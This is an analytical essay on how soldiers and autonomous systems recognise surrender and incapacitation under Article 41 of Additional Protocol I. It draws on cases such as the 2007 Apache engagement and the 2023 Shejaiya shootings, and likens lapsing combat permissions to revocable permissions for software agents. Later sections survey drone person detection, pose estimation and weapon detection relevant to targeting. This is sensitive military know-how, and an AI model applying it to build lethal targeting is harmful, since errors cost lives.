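# Detecting surrender and incapacitation as a test case for revocable permissions in autonomous agents

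## A permission that ends when the enemy surrenders or can no longer fight

The law of armed conflict lets a soldier attack enemy fighters without asking permission for each shot. That permission ends for any enemy who surrenders, is captured or is too badly hurt to fight, even if no superior orders a halt, so the attacker has to notice when this happens. Almost every state accepts the rule, but applying it raises a practical problem that now extends well beyond soldiers, which is how an agent acting under a permission given in advance can tell that the permission has ended.

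An incident from the Iraq war shows how this can go wrong. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023) recount it in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, drawing on US military logs that WikiLeaks published in October 2010. An American Apache helicopter had engaged a truck carrying two insurgents, and the pilots radioed headquarters that the men had come out wanting to surrender. Headquarters relayed a military lawyer's advice that "they cannot surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets". The crew opened fire and eventually killed both men. Jasutis and colleagues agree with a commentator who called the advice "dogmatic and wrong", but add that troops on the ground must make a surrender to an aircraft clear and unequivocal.

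The crew saw what the men were doing, reported it and asked about it, but the answer they got over the radio was wrong.

The pilots were acting under a *standing authorization*, a permission given in advance that covers later acts without a new decision for each. According to the US Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015), American forces create one when certain officials declare an armed group hostile in the rules of engagement. Personnel under those rules may then attack the group's members, even those who are asleep or queuing for a meal, provided they are not out of the fight.

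A *lapse condition* is a fact that ends a standing authorization without anyone giving an order. For example, the legal article *Wounded Combatants, Military Medical Personnel, and the Dilemma of Collateral Risk* says that the authority to attack a combatant "terminates" once he is wounded or sick in the legal sense. *Withdrawal by notice* instead ends a permission through a message from someone with the right to end it, such as a commander who calls off a raid.

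Surrender is a lapse condition that the target himself can trigger. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, defines surrender in its online casebook as a unilateral and unconditional act, because it does not rest on any agreement between the two sides. The men at the truck had no authority over the helicopter crew, but if their surrender was clear, it ended the crew's permission, and headquarters could not prolong it. An agent whose permission ends only by notice may carry on until a message arrives. Under a lapse condition, the agent cannot infer from silence that its permission still holds, and even an explicit confirmation from a superior can be wrong.

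### Article 41 and the three routes out of the fight

The main treaty text is *Additional Protocol I* (1977), which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 for international armed conflicts. Its Article 41 forbids attacks on a person who is *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". A person reaches that status by any of three routes:

- he is in the power of an adverse party;
- he clearly expresses an intention to surrender; or
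- wounds or sickness have left him unconscious or otherwise incapacitated, so that he cannot defend himself.

On every route a proviso applies. He must abstain from any hostile act and must not attempt to escape.

A captured soldier is clearly in the enemy's power, but lawyers disagree about when that power begins. Jean de Preux, in the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, says it begins once the enemy can impose its will, and he extends the protection to an unarmed soldier whom the enemy surprises asleep. The US Department of Defense counts sleeping combatants as lawful targets. Part of the disagreement may arise because a patrol that finds a soldier asleep can take him prisoner, while a bomber crew cannot.

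Incapacitation means being unable to defend oneself, so a wounded man who is aiming a rifle remains a lawful target. An attacker's first shot may incapacitate the target and so end the permission to fire a second.

The proviso makes the protection revocable as well. According to the ICRC commentary, which Jasutis and colleagues summarise, a person commits a hostile act if he resumes combat when the chance arises, tries to communicate with his own side, or destroys equipment. He may then be attacked again until the enemy recognises, or should recognise, that he is once more hors de combat. Because his status can change in either direction, and more than once, a single check at the start of an engagement is not enough.

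Article 41 opens by protecting anyone whom the attacker recognises as hors de combat, and anyone who in the circumstances "should be recognized" as such. A soldier breaks the rule if he fires on someone whose raised hands he saw or ought to have seen. He does not break it if nobody in his position could have detected the surrender. The treaty sets no error rate for these judgments.

A case from before the Protocol suggests that an attacker cannot escape the duty by making surrender impossible to recognise. After the Second World War, a court tried Helmuth von Ruchteschell, who had commanded a German raider, a warship that hunted merchant shipping. The judge advocate, the court's legal adviser, told its members that they could convict him even if no signal of surrender had reached the raider, provided he had deliberately or recklessly prevented the other ship from signalling. This was advice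 to one court on older law, but the reasoning is relevant to anyone who fields a weapon that cannot perceive a surrender.

### Quarter and the duty to call off an attack

Article 40 prohibits ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening an adversary with this, or conducting hostilities on that basis, which closes an obvious way around Article 41. The offence is traditionally called denial of quarter. In 1946, for example, a British military court tried the German general Nikolaus von Falkenhorst on a charge that an order he issued in October 1942 had incited troops to give no quarter to Allied commandos and to kill any they captured. In terms of permissions, a commander may not issue a standing authorization to attack that continues after an enemy surrenders or can no longer fight.

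Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one, that it is subject to special protection, or that the attack may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The article names civilians, civilian objects and specially protected objectives, but not fighters who are hors de combat, so its wording does not expressly cover a surrender in the middle of an attack.

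This hardly matters for the surrendering man himself, because Article 41 already forbids making him the object of attack. Those who plan an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the Protocol, including Article 41, does not prohibit it. The omission matters more for people lying near a lawful target. Sari and Tinkler, in *Collateral Damage and the Enemy*, describe an air strike that leaves every member of an enemy group dead or incapacitated except one, who mounts a heavy machine gun and keeps firing. On the treaty's wording, the commander need not weigh the lives of the wounded before a second strike on the gunner, because the test of excessive harm counts only civilians and civilian objects.

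According to Sari and Tinkler, the US manual broadly accepts that result. It requires feasible precautions to reduce harm to protected persons, but generally leaves wounded combatants on the battlefield out of the proportionality assessment, on the ground that they have accepted the risk of being near military operations. Sari and Tinkler find this puzzling and argue that the ban on unnecessary destruction, together with the duty to "respect and protect" certain enemy personnel, requires an attacker to limit such harm to what is unavoidable and to justify it by the military benefit. Jasutis and colleagues apply the limit on excessive harm to surrendered persons and cite the Protocol, but its text does not go that far. Sari and Tinkler's argument is better founded, though it relies on a reading of general principles that states have not written into a treaty.

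### When a surrender takes effect

The treaties do not specify what a soldier has to do in order to surrender. To fill the gap Jasutis and colleagues set out a three-stage test, drawing on the work of the legal scholar Russell Buchan:

1. Has the person performed a positive act which clearly indicates that he no longer intends to take part in hostilities?
2. Can the opposing force reasonably be expected, in the circumstances, to notice the offer and respond to it?
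3. Has the person submitted unconditionally to the authority of his captor?

The law presumes that an enemy combatant is a threat, and at the opening stage he must rebut that presumption. The European Court of Human Rights took a strict view in *Korbely v. Hungary* (2008), a case about the Hungarian uprising of 1956. Tamás Kaszás, an insurgent leader, had hidden a handgun in his coat. When one of the men present revealed it, Kaszás quarrelled with the officer in charge and then drew the gun. The officer gave the order to fire, and Kaszás died in the shooting. The Court was not convinced that he had laid down his arms, and it held that a person who means to surrender must at least raise his hands.

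The second stage concerns the attacker's position. During the Gulf War of 1991, American tanks fitted with plough blades broke through Iraqi defences and filled in the trenches, burying soldiers who had tried to surrender. In a report to Congress, the US government defended this by arguing that an offer of surrender must come when the other side can receive it and act on it. The government was defending its own forces, but the principle is widely accepted. By the same principle, it may be reasonable to expect a commander who has night-vision goggles or good binoculars to use them before firing, provided that the time this takes does not compromise the military objective.

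The words "respond to it" are harder. Under the US manual, a surrender protects a person only if it is *feasible* for the other side to accept it. Jasutis and colleagues give the manual's example of an anti-aircraft crew who fire on one aircraft and raise their hands seconds before a second one attacks, when the pilot plainly cannot land and take them prisoner. They object that Article 41 contains no such condition, and that the word "offer" wrongly implies that the other side is free to decline. But their own second stage requires judging whether a response is reasonable, which restores part of the American condition.

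Recognizing a surrender is different from taking custody of the person. The phrase "should be recognized" already covers recognition. On custody, Article 41 requires captors to release prisoners they cannot evacuate because of unusual combat conditions. It would be odd if the same inability to hold prisoners justified shooting them before capture. This matters particularly for aircraft and drones, which can hold their fire but can seldom take anyone prisoner. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but the ICRC regards the ban on attacking persons hors de combat as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

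At the third stage, surrender becomes a continuing obligation to submit. A person who refuses to kneel, keep still or place his hands behind his back has not submitted. Jasutis and colleagues presume that only reasonable demands count, so a captor may not order a prisoner into danger and then treat refusal as a hostile act.

### Weapons and software that act on advance permission

An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Sparrow's *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015) uses an equivalent definition from the US Department of Defense. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) adds that the weapon's sensors detect heat, shape, movement or some other signal, and that a match with a generalised target profile triggers the strike. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and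 some landmines meet it.

Activating an autonomous weapon is a clear case of standing authorization, since the user does not know whom or what it will strike, or exactly when. The ICRC therefore holds that the user must ensure at activation that every possible strike within the area and period of operation will be lawful, allowing for foreseeable changes. But a person's status can change within seconds. The ICRC concludes that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, whose legal classification is more stable. That would remove much of the difficulty but not all, because a warship's crew can surrender.

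The ICRC also connects these weapons with Article 40. If a force releases a swarm of anti-personnel weapons that cannot recognise a surrendering or helpless enemy, multiple strikes on people already hors de combat are foreseeable. The ICRC argues that this may amount to denial of quarter, depending on the circumstances and manner of use, even if no commander gives an order to leave no survivors.

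A *software agent* is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks with digital tools such as email, a web browser or a payment account. One such agent might have permission to pay a supplier's invoices for as long as a contract runs. The end of the contract is a lapse condition, and a message from the owner telling the agent to stop paying is withdrawal by notice. Fraud is possible here too, much as an enemy might commit *perfidy*, which means killing, injuring or capturing an opponent by faking a protected status such as surrender.

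| | Soldier or autonomous weapon | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Advance permission | Rules of engagement or activation cover later attacks | Instructions and account access cover later actions |
| Changing facts | The target surrenders, falls captive or collapses | A contract ends or a customer cancels an order |
| Possible deception | An enemy feigns surrender or injury | An outsider forges a cancellation or a renewal |
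| Lethality | A mistake can kill | A mistake more often costs money, data or privacy |
| Reversibility | Nobody can undo a death | Varies: a backup can restore a deleted file, but nothing recalls a leaked secret |
| Notice from the owner | A commander can order a halt if the weapon has a working link; a mine has none | The owner can usually send a message, but the agent may act before reading it |

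## How surrender has been signalled and misread

The treaties leave how to surrender to custom, and American guidance for the Iraq war was no more specific. Channel 4 News' *Iraq's secret war logs surrender and die* quotes a 2005 US handbook under which a fighter may surrender "by any means that communicates the intent to give up", with the caveat that there is no clear rule for what counts.

When a whole unit gives up, its commanders usually negotiate or at least reach an official agreement, as Lynn points out in *Leaving the Fight*. Individuals and small groups under fire have no time for that, so they depend on gestures and on the other side reading them correctly.

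### Signals on land, at sea and in the air

On land, a soldier who wants to surrender normally puts down his weapon and raises his hands. Many military manuals accept this combination. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I, which Jasutis and colleagues quote, adds that a soldier taken by surprise may raise his arms while still carrying a weapon. An observer who waits for the weapon to drop will therefore miss some surrenders.

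The meaning of the white flag is less settled. The ICRC casebook and the Dominican Republic's military manual both include it among the signs of surrender. Traditionally, though, it means only that the people showing it want to talk, and several states expressly deny that waving it means surrender. Under the traditional rule, those who raise the flag must stop firing and then come forward. A soldier who takes the flag as a surrender may walk out to collect prisoners instead of waiting for the other side to approach.

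A clear gesture can also come too late. New Zealand's doctrine lets its forces wait for a lull in the fighting, or for reinforcements, before accepting an enemy's surrender. Jasutis and colleagues give the example of an attacking infantryman who throws down his rifle fifty metres from the enemy's trench while his unit is still charging. He cannot reasonably expect the defenders to stop and take him prisoner.

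According to Sparrow, a tank crew typically surrenders by turning the turret to the rear, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle. Warships signal surrender with flags and lights, traditionally by lowering their own flag. The crew of a submerged submarine can announce surrender by underwater telephone, which carries speech through the water as sound. They can also surface and fly a white flag while moving onto the deck or into boats.

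States have not agreed on a signal that the crew of an aircraft in flight can use to surrender. Jasutis and colleagues suggest that a pilot could announce his surrender by radio, jettison his weapons and lower his landing gear. A pilot can also bail out, since the law forbids attacks on airmen who parachute from their aircraft, but he then gives up the aircraft.

People on the ground who want to surrender to an aircraft have to use the signals of land warfare, such as raising their hands or waving something white. They may not know whether the crew has seen the signal, and the crew has no standard way to acknowledge it.

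### Guadalcanal, 1942

An observer can fail to recognise a real surrender or incapacitation (a *missed surrender*) or treat someone as surrendered or incapacitated who is not (a *false alarm*). The Goettge patrol appears to have acted on a false alarm.

In August 1942, US Marines on Guadalcanal, in the Solomon Islands, had two signs that Japanese troops west of the Matanikau River might surrender. On 12 August they captured a soldier named Sakado. According to Pacific Wrecks, he believed the troops there were disorganised, hungry and in poor health, and that the Americans could persuade them to surrender. The Marines also had a report of a white flag at a beach in the area.

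The Marines planning the patrol could not observe the Japanese force for themselves. They had the opinion of one prisoner, Sakado, and a reported sighting of a flag, and they could not tell from either who had raised the flag or whether the other troops shared Sakado's view.

Lieutenant Colonel Frank Goettge, the intelligence officer of the First Marine Division, believed the prisoner and turned a heavily armed reconnaissance into a mission to bring in starving men. His party of 25 included an interpreter, a doctor, riflemen and much of the intelligence section. Only three came back, all wounded, and the first reached a Marine command post on 13 August.

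The Marines had inferred a surrender from a piece of cloth and a prisoner's guess. It remains unclear whether the Japanese had set a trap or the patrol had blundered into an encampment of displaced naval troops. If the patrol had blundered, the Japanese had neither offered to surrender nor pretended to.

### Goose Green, 1982

During the Falklands War, Argentine soldiers raised a white flag while a British parachute battalion was attacking towards the schoolhouse at Goose Green. The British could see the flag but could not tell whether it applied to every Argentine position within range. Lieutenant James Barry, a platoon commander, took the flag as an offer of surrender and went forward with two soldiers to accept, but Argentine fire killed all three.

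Accounts differ on what the Argentines intended. Jasutis and colleagues report that one group was apparently trying to surrender and another was not. The distinction matters legally because soldiers who fire from behind their own white flag arguably commit perfidy, while others who fire without knowing about the flag have not feigned surrender. The airborne forces archive ParaData describes a misunderstanding in which the Argentines thought Barry wanted to surrender and he thought they wanted to. It also says that friendly fire from Darwin Hill, which British troops had already taken, added to the confusion.

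In the archive's version, the flag may have been a request to talk rather than an offer to surrender, and an officer walking towards it would have looked as if he were surrendering. The Argentines could also have taken the British fire to mean that any truce was over. On either account, the traditional rule that those who raise the flag come forward would have kept Barry under cover.

### Faylaka Island, 1991

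The Pioneer was a small unmanned aircraft that the US Navy used to find targets and observe where shells landed. During the Gulf War, according to the U.S. Navy's *RQ-2A Pioneer Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)*, the battleship *Missouri* used one to direct heavy gunfire onto Iraqi defences on Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City. The battleship *Wisconsin* then sent its own Pioneer over the island at low altitude so the defenders would hear the engine and know they were targets. The Iraqis waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets at it.

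The *Wisconsin* was still over the horizon, so its crew could see the men only through the aircraft's camera. The crew concluded that the Iraqis wanted to surrender and asked the ship's captain what to do with them. US ground troops later captured the men, according to the Smithsonian National Air and Space Museum.

*Drone of the Day*, a post by the writer of the book *Unmanned*, says that the book "completely debunked" the story, but the post doesn't give the evidence. The Navy insists that the surrender did happen. It is more cautious about similar episodes, saying that people signalled to every Pioneer unit at various times, "possibly" to show that they were willing to surrender. The museum's account and the many popular retellings seem to derive from the Navy's, so they add little independent support.

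If the Navy's account is right, the signal worked partly because the aircraft carried only a camera. The guns were on a ship many miles away, and the people watching the pictures had time to ask a question before anyone fired again.

### Near Baghdad, 2007

The Apache crew who were advised that nobody can surrender to an aircraft had understood that two men were trying to surrender. Their log, dated 22 February 2007, does not describe the men's gesture, but the crew had evidently seen enough to interpret it.

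Common Dreams (2010) published a longer extract from the log, with a detail missing from the most widely circulated versions. According to the log, the men came out, then got back into the truck and headed north before the crew was cleared to fire. A missile then missed the men and they ran into a shack, where the crew killed both after getting new approval.

The drive north complicates the legal case, because a person who tries to escape loses the protection of surrender. But it does not justify the lawyer's advice, because the reason recorded in the log would have applied equally if the men had stood beside the truck with their hands up. The log also records no attempt by the crew to tell the men what to do, so they may have driven off because nobody had acknowledged their surrender.

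Two legal experts rejected the advice. Claude Bruderlein of Harvard University said in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US Apache guns down surrendering insurgents* (2011) that people who surrender are protected whether or not the attacker can capture them. Mark Ellis of the International Bar Association told Channel 4 News that the law protected a man the pilot thought was surrendering, whether he surrendered to a soldier, a tank or an aircraft.

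According to other logs, helicopter crews could handle such a surrender. On 10 January 2007 a crew fired eight rockets at a white truck. Two people got out and surrendered to the helicopter, and a ground force detained them. On another occasion a helicopter team killed two of three men who had fled on a motorcycle, then kept the third in sight until troops arrived to detain him. Channel 4 News could not independently verify the leaked files, but if they are accurate, holding fire and keeping watch was an established option.

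### Shejaiya, 2023

On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City, killed three Israeli hostages who had escaped their captors. The hostages were civilians, so this was not legally an enemy surrender, but they used the signs of surrender and the soldiers mistook them for enemy fighters.

All three had taken off their shirts, and one carried a stick with a makeshift white flag. The soldier who first saw them was in a building several dozen metres away, according to The Times of Israel's *Initial IDF probe* (2023). The IDF's *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023) found that the man with the flag was standing where the soldier had only a limited view. Ynetnews reports that the soldier saw a white flag but said nobody was waving it. Footage showed the three standing with it for 20 to 30 seconds.

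The soldier believed Hamas was trying to lure the troops into a trap. He shouted "terrorists!" and opened fire, killing two of the hostages, while the third fled. Commanders ordered their men to hold fire. About fifteen minutes later, the battalion commander heard cries for help in Hebrew, repeated the order and called to the hostage to come out. When he did, two soldiers who had not heard the order over the noise of a nearby tank shot him dead.

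The second order was a withdrawal by notice. The commander had recognised what was happening and given the right order, but it did not reach two of the men with rifles.

The troops had already discounted several earlier signs:

- On 10 December they found a note reading "Help" in Hebrew at a tunnel exit, next to a Hamas operative's identity card. They took it for bait, and the army found nothing to link it to hostages nearby.
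- On the same day, soldiers fighting around a building heard voices inside shouting "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew. They suspected a ruse. A camera on an army dog that died in the fight later showed that the voices were real.
- On 14 December a drone filmed signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" on a building 200 metres from where the three men died. Blue barrels of a kind common at booby-trapped sites stood nearby, so the troops suspected a trap again.

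The suspicion had a basis, since the army says its soldiers had met real attempts to lure them into rigged buildings. But it also led the troops to explain each piece of evidence the same way, when the shouts and signs should have made a genuine appeal more plausible by the time three unarmed men appeared. The chief of staff later called for better reporting of possible hostage signs from the field to headquarters.

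The army's statements about the soldiers' conduct are hard to reconcile. An Israeli official said that the shooting broke the rules of engagement, DW reported, and Israel Hayom's *New details troubling questions emerge as IDF releases initial findings* (2023) says that those rules barred live fire at people carrying a white flag. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, agreed that the soldiers should have confirmed whom they were facing before they fired, but also said that they "carried out the right action to the best of their understanding". If the rules did bar such fire, suspicion of a trap was a reason to keep a distance and order the men to stop, but it did not permit the soldiers to shoot. Accounts of the flag also conflict, because according to the army's findings one of the men was waving it.

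### Five causes of failure

In these cases, the failure occurred at different points between the gesture and the decision to fire. Some failures had more than one cause, and accounts of the deaths at Goose Green differ on what caused them.

| Cause | Example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Signal not seen | Iraqi soldiers whom American ploughs buried in their trenches in 1991, on the US government's account | A better view, or a pause before the assault |
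| Signal ambiguous | The reported white flag on Guadalcanal | A request for clarification from a safe distance |
| Only part of a unit surrendering | Goose Green, as Jasutis and colleagues tell it | Making the surrendering group come forward |
| Signal seen but distrusted | The first shots at the hostages in Shejaiya | Orders to halt and a check from cover |
| Signal understood but refused | The Apache crew in 2007 | Correct legal advice |

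Better detection would have done little to prevent these two failures. A sharper camera would not have changed the lawyer's advice to the Apache crew, and the soldier in Shejaiya reportedly knew about the white flag. A machine that detected every raised hand could still repeat the failures if it was instructed to disregard the signal or if it treated every gesture as a probable trick.

A surrender that starts clearly can also become ambiguous. Jasutis and colleagues imagine forty soldiers who lay down their weapons 200 metres from a trench and walk towards it. At fifty metres, twenty of them begin to run. They may be attacking, or they may be fleeing their own side's fire. Jasutis and colleagues ask whether anyone had told the soldiers to walk slowly, but conclude that the captors may attack the runners. That seems too quick, because if nobody gave the instruction, unarmed men running from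 danger have not obviously resumed the fight. Where time allows, the captors could reasonably shout an order to stop first.

When only some members of a unit surrender, the attacker has to judge each person separately, because a single status for the whole unit would be wrong for some of them. In another example, several soldiers leave a trench with their hands raised while others keep shooting. The attacker may keep fighting the shooters, even if those who have surrendered could be caught in the crossfire, but may not aim at those who have surrendered.

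### When soldiers surrender

Individual cases cannot show how common surrender is or when to expect it. *Until the Bitter End?* (Lehmann and Zhukov, 2017) examines both questions statistically, using data on 597 battles in 82 wars between states from 1939 to 2011. Those wars make up about 83 percent of a standard list for the period. Each of the 1,720 observations pairs one participant in a battle with one of its opponents.

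The argument starts from a coordination problem. A soldier gains little by fighting on if most of his comrades are about to stop, so he looks for clues about what they will do. One clue is news that other units have surrendered. If soldiers respond to it, surrender in one battle should lead to more surrender in later ones.

To test this, Lehmann and Zhukov estimated how the number of soldiers who surrendered in a battle, on a logarithmic scale, depended on surrenders in earlier battles of the same war. They combined the earlier surrenders into a weighted sum:

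W = Σ yₜ / (1 + r)^(T − t)

yₜ is the surrender figure for a battle that began at time t, and T is the start of the current battle. The discount rate r sets how quickly older events lose weight. At r = 0, every earlier battle counts equally. The calculation was run separately for surrenders in the soldier's own army and surrenders by other armies fighting the same opponent.

With earlier battles weighted by time, an increase of one standard deviation in past surrenders was associated with an increase of 0.27 standard deviations in surrenders in the current battle (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.32). For other armies facing the same opponent, the figure was 0.24 (0.18 to 0.31). Weighting by distance instead gave estimates of 0.23 and 0.19.

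In a simulation of Soviet forces in an average summer battle of the Second World War, the model predicts that 68,880 soldiers will surrender if there are no recent Soviet prisoners. The prediction rises to 296,556 if there are 300,000 recent prisoners, roughly the number the Germans took at Smolensk in 1941.

Surrender by senior officers had a similar effect on their troops. Where past surrenders by commanders in the same army were one standard deviation higher, surrenders among the rank and file were 0.13 to 0.25 standard deviations higher. How soldiers could expect to be treated as prisoners may also matter. Past surrenders had a clear effect where the opponent had ratified the Geneva Conventions, but no discernible effect in the roughly 30 percent of cases where it had not. National power, type of government and conscription explained almost none of the variation between battles.

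Armies that are losing also tend to surrender, so past surrenders might predict later ones only because they reflect past defeats. Lehmann and Zhukov checked this by replacing past surrenders with past casualties, and then with the ratio of enemy to friendly losses. Neither predicted surrender. Their analysis also allowed for lasting differences between armies and between wars. These checks make contagion more plausible but don't prove it, since an encirclement or a collapse of supplies can force several units to give up in succession even if none has heard about the others. The best-fitting discount rates were also close to zero, which Lehmann and Zhukov take to mean that older surrenders counted about as much as recent ones. That is hard to reconcile with an account in which soldiers react to fresh news.

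Even as a correlation, the result helps someone judge whether raised hands mean surrender. Surrenders come in clusters, so a soldier or machine that assumes surrender is equally likely throughout a war will be too sceptical when an enemy army is giving up in large numbers.

### Missing witnesses

These statistics count people who lived to become prisoners. A soldier shot with his hands up appears in the data as killed, if he appears at all. Lehmann and Zhukov can therefore estimate how many soldiers surrendered in a battle, but not how many tried and failed.

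Military records have the same gap. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism compared one American log, from 31 July 2004, with leaked video of what appears to be the same event. The log records that an aircraft destroyed a vehicle and that one man died at the side of the road. Without the video, it would read as a routine entry about an insurgent's death. In the video, the man leaves his car with his hands behind his head, although Channel 4 News describes them as raised in the air. Channel 4 also cautions that nobody can be certain he was surrendering.

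According to Ynetnews, the soldiers decided to check the identities of the men killed in Shejaiya only after noticing that one of them looked Western. If the dead had been Palestinians, the army might never have examined the footage or learned how long the white flag had been visible.

Documented cases over-represent attackers who noticed a signal, because a crew that reports a surrender over the radio leaves a record, while a crew that never sees the gesture has nothing to report and may have killed the only other witness. This may be why none of the five cases began with a signal that nobody saw. Sparrow suggests, as one possible standard for autonomous weapons, that they should recognise surrender at least as well as soldiers actually do in the field, but logs and prisoner counts cannot show how often soldiers fail to recognise it.

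## What a machine must perceive to recognise surrender

Nobody knows how often soldiers miss a surrender, but engineers can measure how well machines do parts of the same job. To recognise a surrender from a camera's pixels, a system has to detect a person, track that person across frames, estimate their posture, check for weapons, interpret how all this changes over time and attribute each act to the right individual.

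Errors accumulate across the six steps. If each step worked 95 percent of the time and failures were independent, all six would succeed only about 74 percent of the time (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). Real failures are not independent, because a poor view spoils several steps at once. However, a system that can watch for several seconds gets more than one attempt.

### Finding and following a person

A person 100 metres or more from a drone may cover only a few pixels. According to the survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), one standard detector lost half its accuracy and another lost 30 percent when researchers applied them to aerial images instead of ground-level photographs.

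Training on aerial images helps. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, studied drones that search for missing hikers. They trained a small standard detector on mountain search images, then tested it on footage from a site not in its training data. From about 117 metres up, its 16 strongest detections included a walking person in as many as 92 percent of frames. The test covered only one walker at one site, and including the person among 16 candidates is far from reliable identification. The detector rarely found a person who stayed still.

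That matters because a person who surrenders is supposed to stop moving. A weapon that targets people will not aim at someone it fails to detect, but one that targets vehicles may destroy a tank and kill the crew standing beside it with their hands up.

Operators also have to choose how confident the software must be before it reports a person. Venkat and Anjali set this threshold at one location and tried it at others, where the detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false detections as they had aimed for. A threshold that works on a test range may therefore not work at the front. Venkat and Anjali also sent the 16 most promising image crops from each frame to a larger model on the ground. This raised the share of people found from 44.9 to 53.7 percent but did not reliably reduce false detections.

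Flying lower makes each person look bigger. *HEROIC* (2026), which describes a team of search robots, gives a formula for the effect of height on coverage. If a detector works up to a distance R, a drone at height a can find people on the ground within a circle of radius

d = √(R² − a²)

With a detection range of R = 50 metres, a drone flying at 30 metres covers a circle on the ground 40 metres in radius, but at 50 metres it can detect only what is directly beneath it. Near that height the camera also looks steeply downwards, which makes posture and actions harder to recognise.

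Once the software has found a person, it has to keep track of him. *BLINDSPOT* (2025) describes a system that lets bystanders signal their privacy preferences to a camera's owner with a hand gesture. The system first gives each hand a stable identity across frames, and it treats any hand it cannot match with an earlier one as new. On a battlefield, software using this method might treat a soldier who reappears from behind smoke or a wall as a new person, and lose the record that he had thrown away his rifle.

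### Posture and weapons

Pose-estimation software marks the positions of joints and facial features, often 17 points per person. In *FlyPose*, Farooq, Brenner and Stütz (2026) developed a version for drones flying at up to 40 metres. They measured its accuracy by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the software misses people or misplaces their joints, but is not the percentage of correct poses. Their most accurate model scored 73.18 on a standard drone dataset, compared with an earlier published result of 56.9, but they could not run it on the drone's computer. The version that did run on board scored 65.76 and took about 20 milliseconds per image with one person in view.

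Once a machine has located a person's joints, a simple rule can identify a raised hand. *Robotic Nonprehensile Object Transportation with a Hanging Tray* (2026) describes a robot that steers towards people who put a hand up. To label the training images, the researchers averaged the heights of the nose, eyes and ears, and counted a hand as raised if either wrist was higher. This works when the camera sees people from the side. From directly overhead, a wrist that appears above the head in the picture may be stretched out in front. The rule also relies on facial points, which Farooq and colleagues found harder to locate from the air than the rest of the body.

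A more direct problem was that when their detector viewed a person from above, the box it drew often left out an extended arm or included a background object that resembled one. The pose software examines only what is inside the box, so it may miss the arm that signals surrender. It also performed poorly when one box contained several people close together, as might happen when a group surrenders side by side.

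Thermal cameras help in the dark. After Farooq and colleagues added more aerial training data, including thermal images, their detector's score on a thermal test set rose from about 7 to 53. But the estimated poses were still less reliable than those from daylight colour images, and the software more often confused left and right limbs. Neither this study nor Venkat and Anjali's measured the effect of smoke.

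Posture does not show whether someone is armed. *ArmFormer* (2025) presents a lightweight model that marks out several kinds of weapon in an image. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) tests a detector on 1,700 drone images, including thermal and night-vision versions, and artillery is one of the object classes. Still images like these can show whether a weapon is in view, but not whether a soldier has just put it down or could still reach it.

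Sparrow suggested in 2015 that a machine might identify an enemy soldier by a body-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. That rule would still classify a man as armed if he had just dropped his rifle at his feet. Software can also detect weapons that are not there. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), the ethicist Nathan Wood, who defends the use of autonomous weapons, gives a hypothetical example of an armed drone that mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Finding no weapon is also weak evidence that a person is unarmed, since he can hide a handgun in his coat, as Tamás Kaszás did in Hungary in 1956.

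### Actions over time

A single frame might show a man crouching with one hand on a rifle, but not whether he is putting it down or picking it up, so a system needs video to tell the two apart. *UAV-Human*, a large public dataset of actions filmed from drones, has separate classes for dropping something and picking something up.

In *UAV-OVO*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this dataset to measure how viewing angle affects recognition of 155 actions. They trained video models on footage shot with the camera pointing no more than 30 degrees below the horizontal. One of the better models correctly identified the action in 66.45 percent of new clips from similar angles, but in only 33.94 percent of clips from angles steeper than 40 degrees. Each test set had 3,100 videos with the same mix of actions, so a harder mix does not explain the drop. Their correction method reached only 35.55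 percent at the steeper angles.

Guessing would be right less than 1 percent of the time, so the model still recognised a good deal from above. The benchmark deliberately excluded steep footage from training, and a developer who included it would probably get better results. But a drone hovering over someone trying to surrender to it would see them from this steep angle. *ATRACT* (2026), on drones that help with casualty triage, also lists motion blur, obstructed views, small figures and body parts that hide one another as causes of error.

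Older gesture studies report much higher accuracy. Perera, Law and Chahl (2019), in *UAV-GESTURE*, reached 91.9 percent on 13 aircraft-handling signals. In 2021, *Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* reported 99.09 percent on its own test data. In these tests, a cooperative person performed one of a few agreed signals, which is easier to recognise than a surrender among everything else that soldiers do with their arms.

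The system then has to attribute each act to the right person. The *BLINDSPOT* software checks where a gesture takes place so that it can reject a hand moving elsewhere in the picture, such as someone waving to a friend. In combat, a rifle may lie on the ground between two men, only one of whom has given up. A flag is harder to attribute because the picture may not show whose surrender it signals, a problem that a sharper image would not have solved at Goose Green.

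### No public test of surrender

No public dataset appears to test whether a machine can recognise surrender. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposed training software on online videos to recognise protected people from their situation, but the data had not yet been collected. The software would identify people taking part in combat and treat everyone else as protected.

Existing datasets serve purposes other than recognising surrender. The classes in *UAV-Human* include drinking, applauding, cheering and waving. *A Novel Taxonomy for Human Activity Recognition* reviewed ten public drone datasets and criticised their categories as broad and inconsistent. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025) describes a military collection of about 7,400 images, taken from drones and ground robots to train software to write captions for intelligence work.

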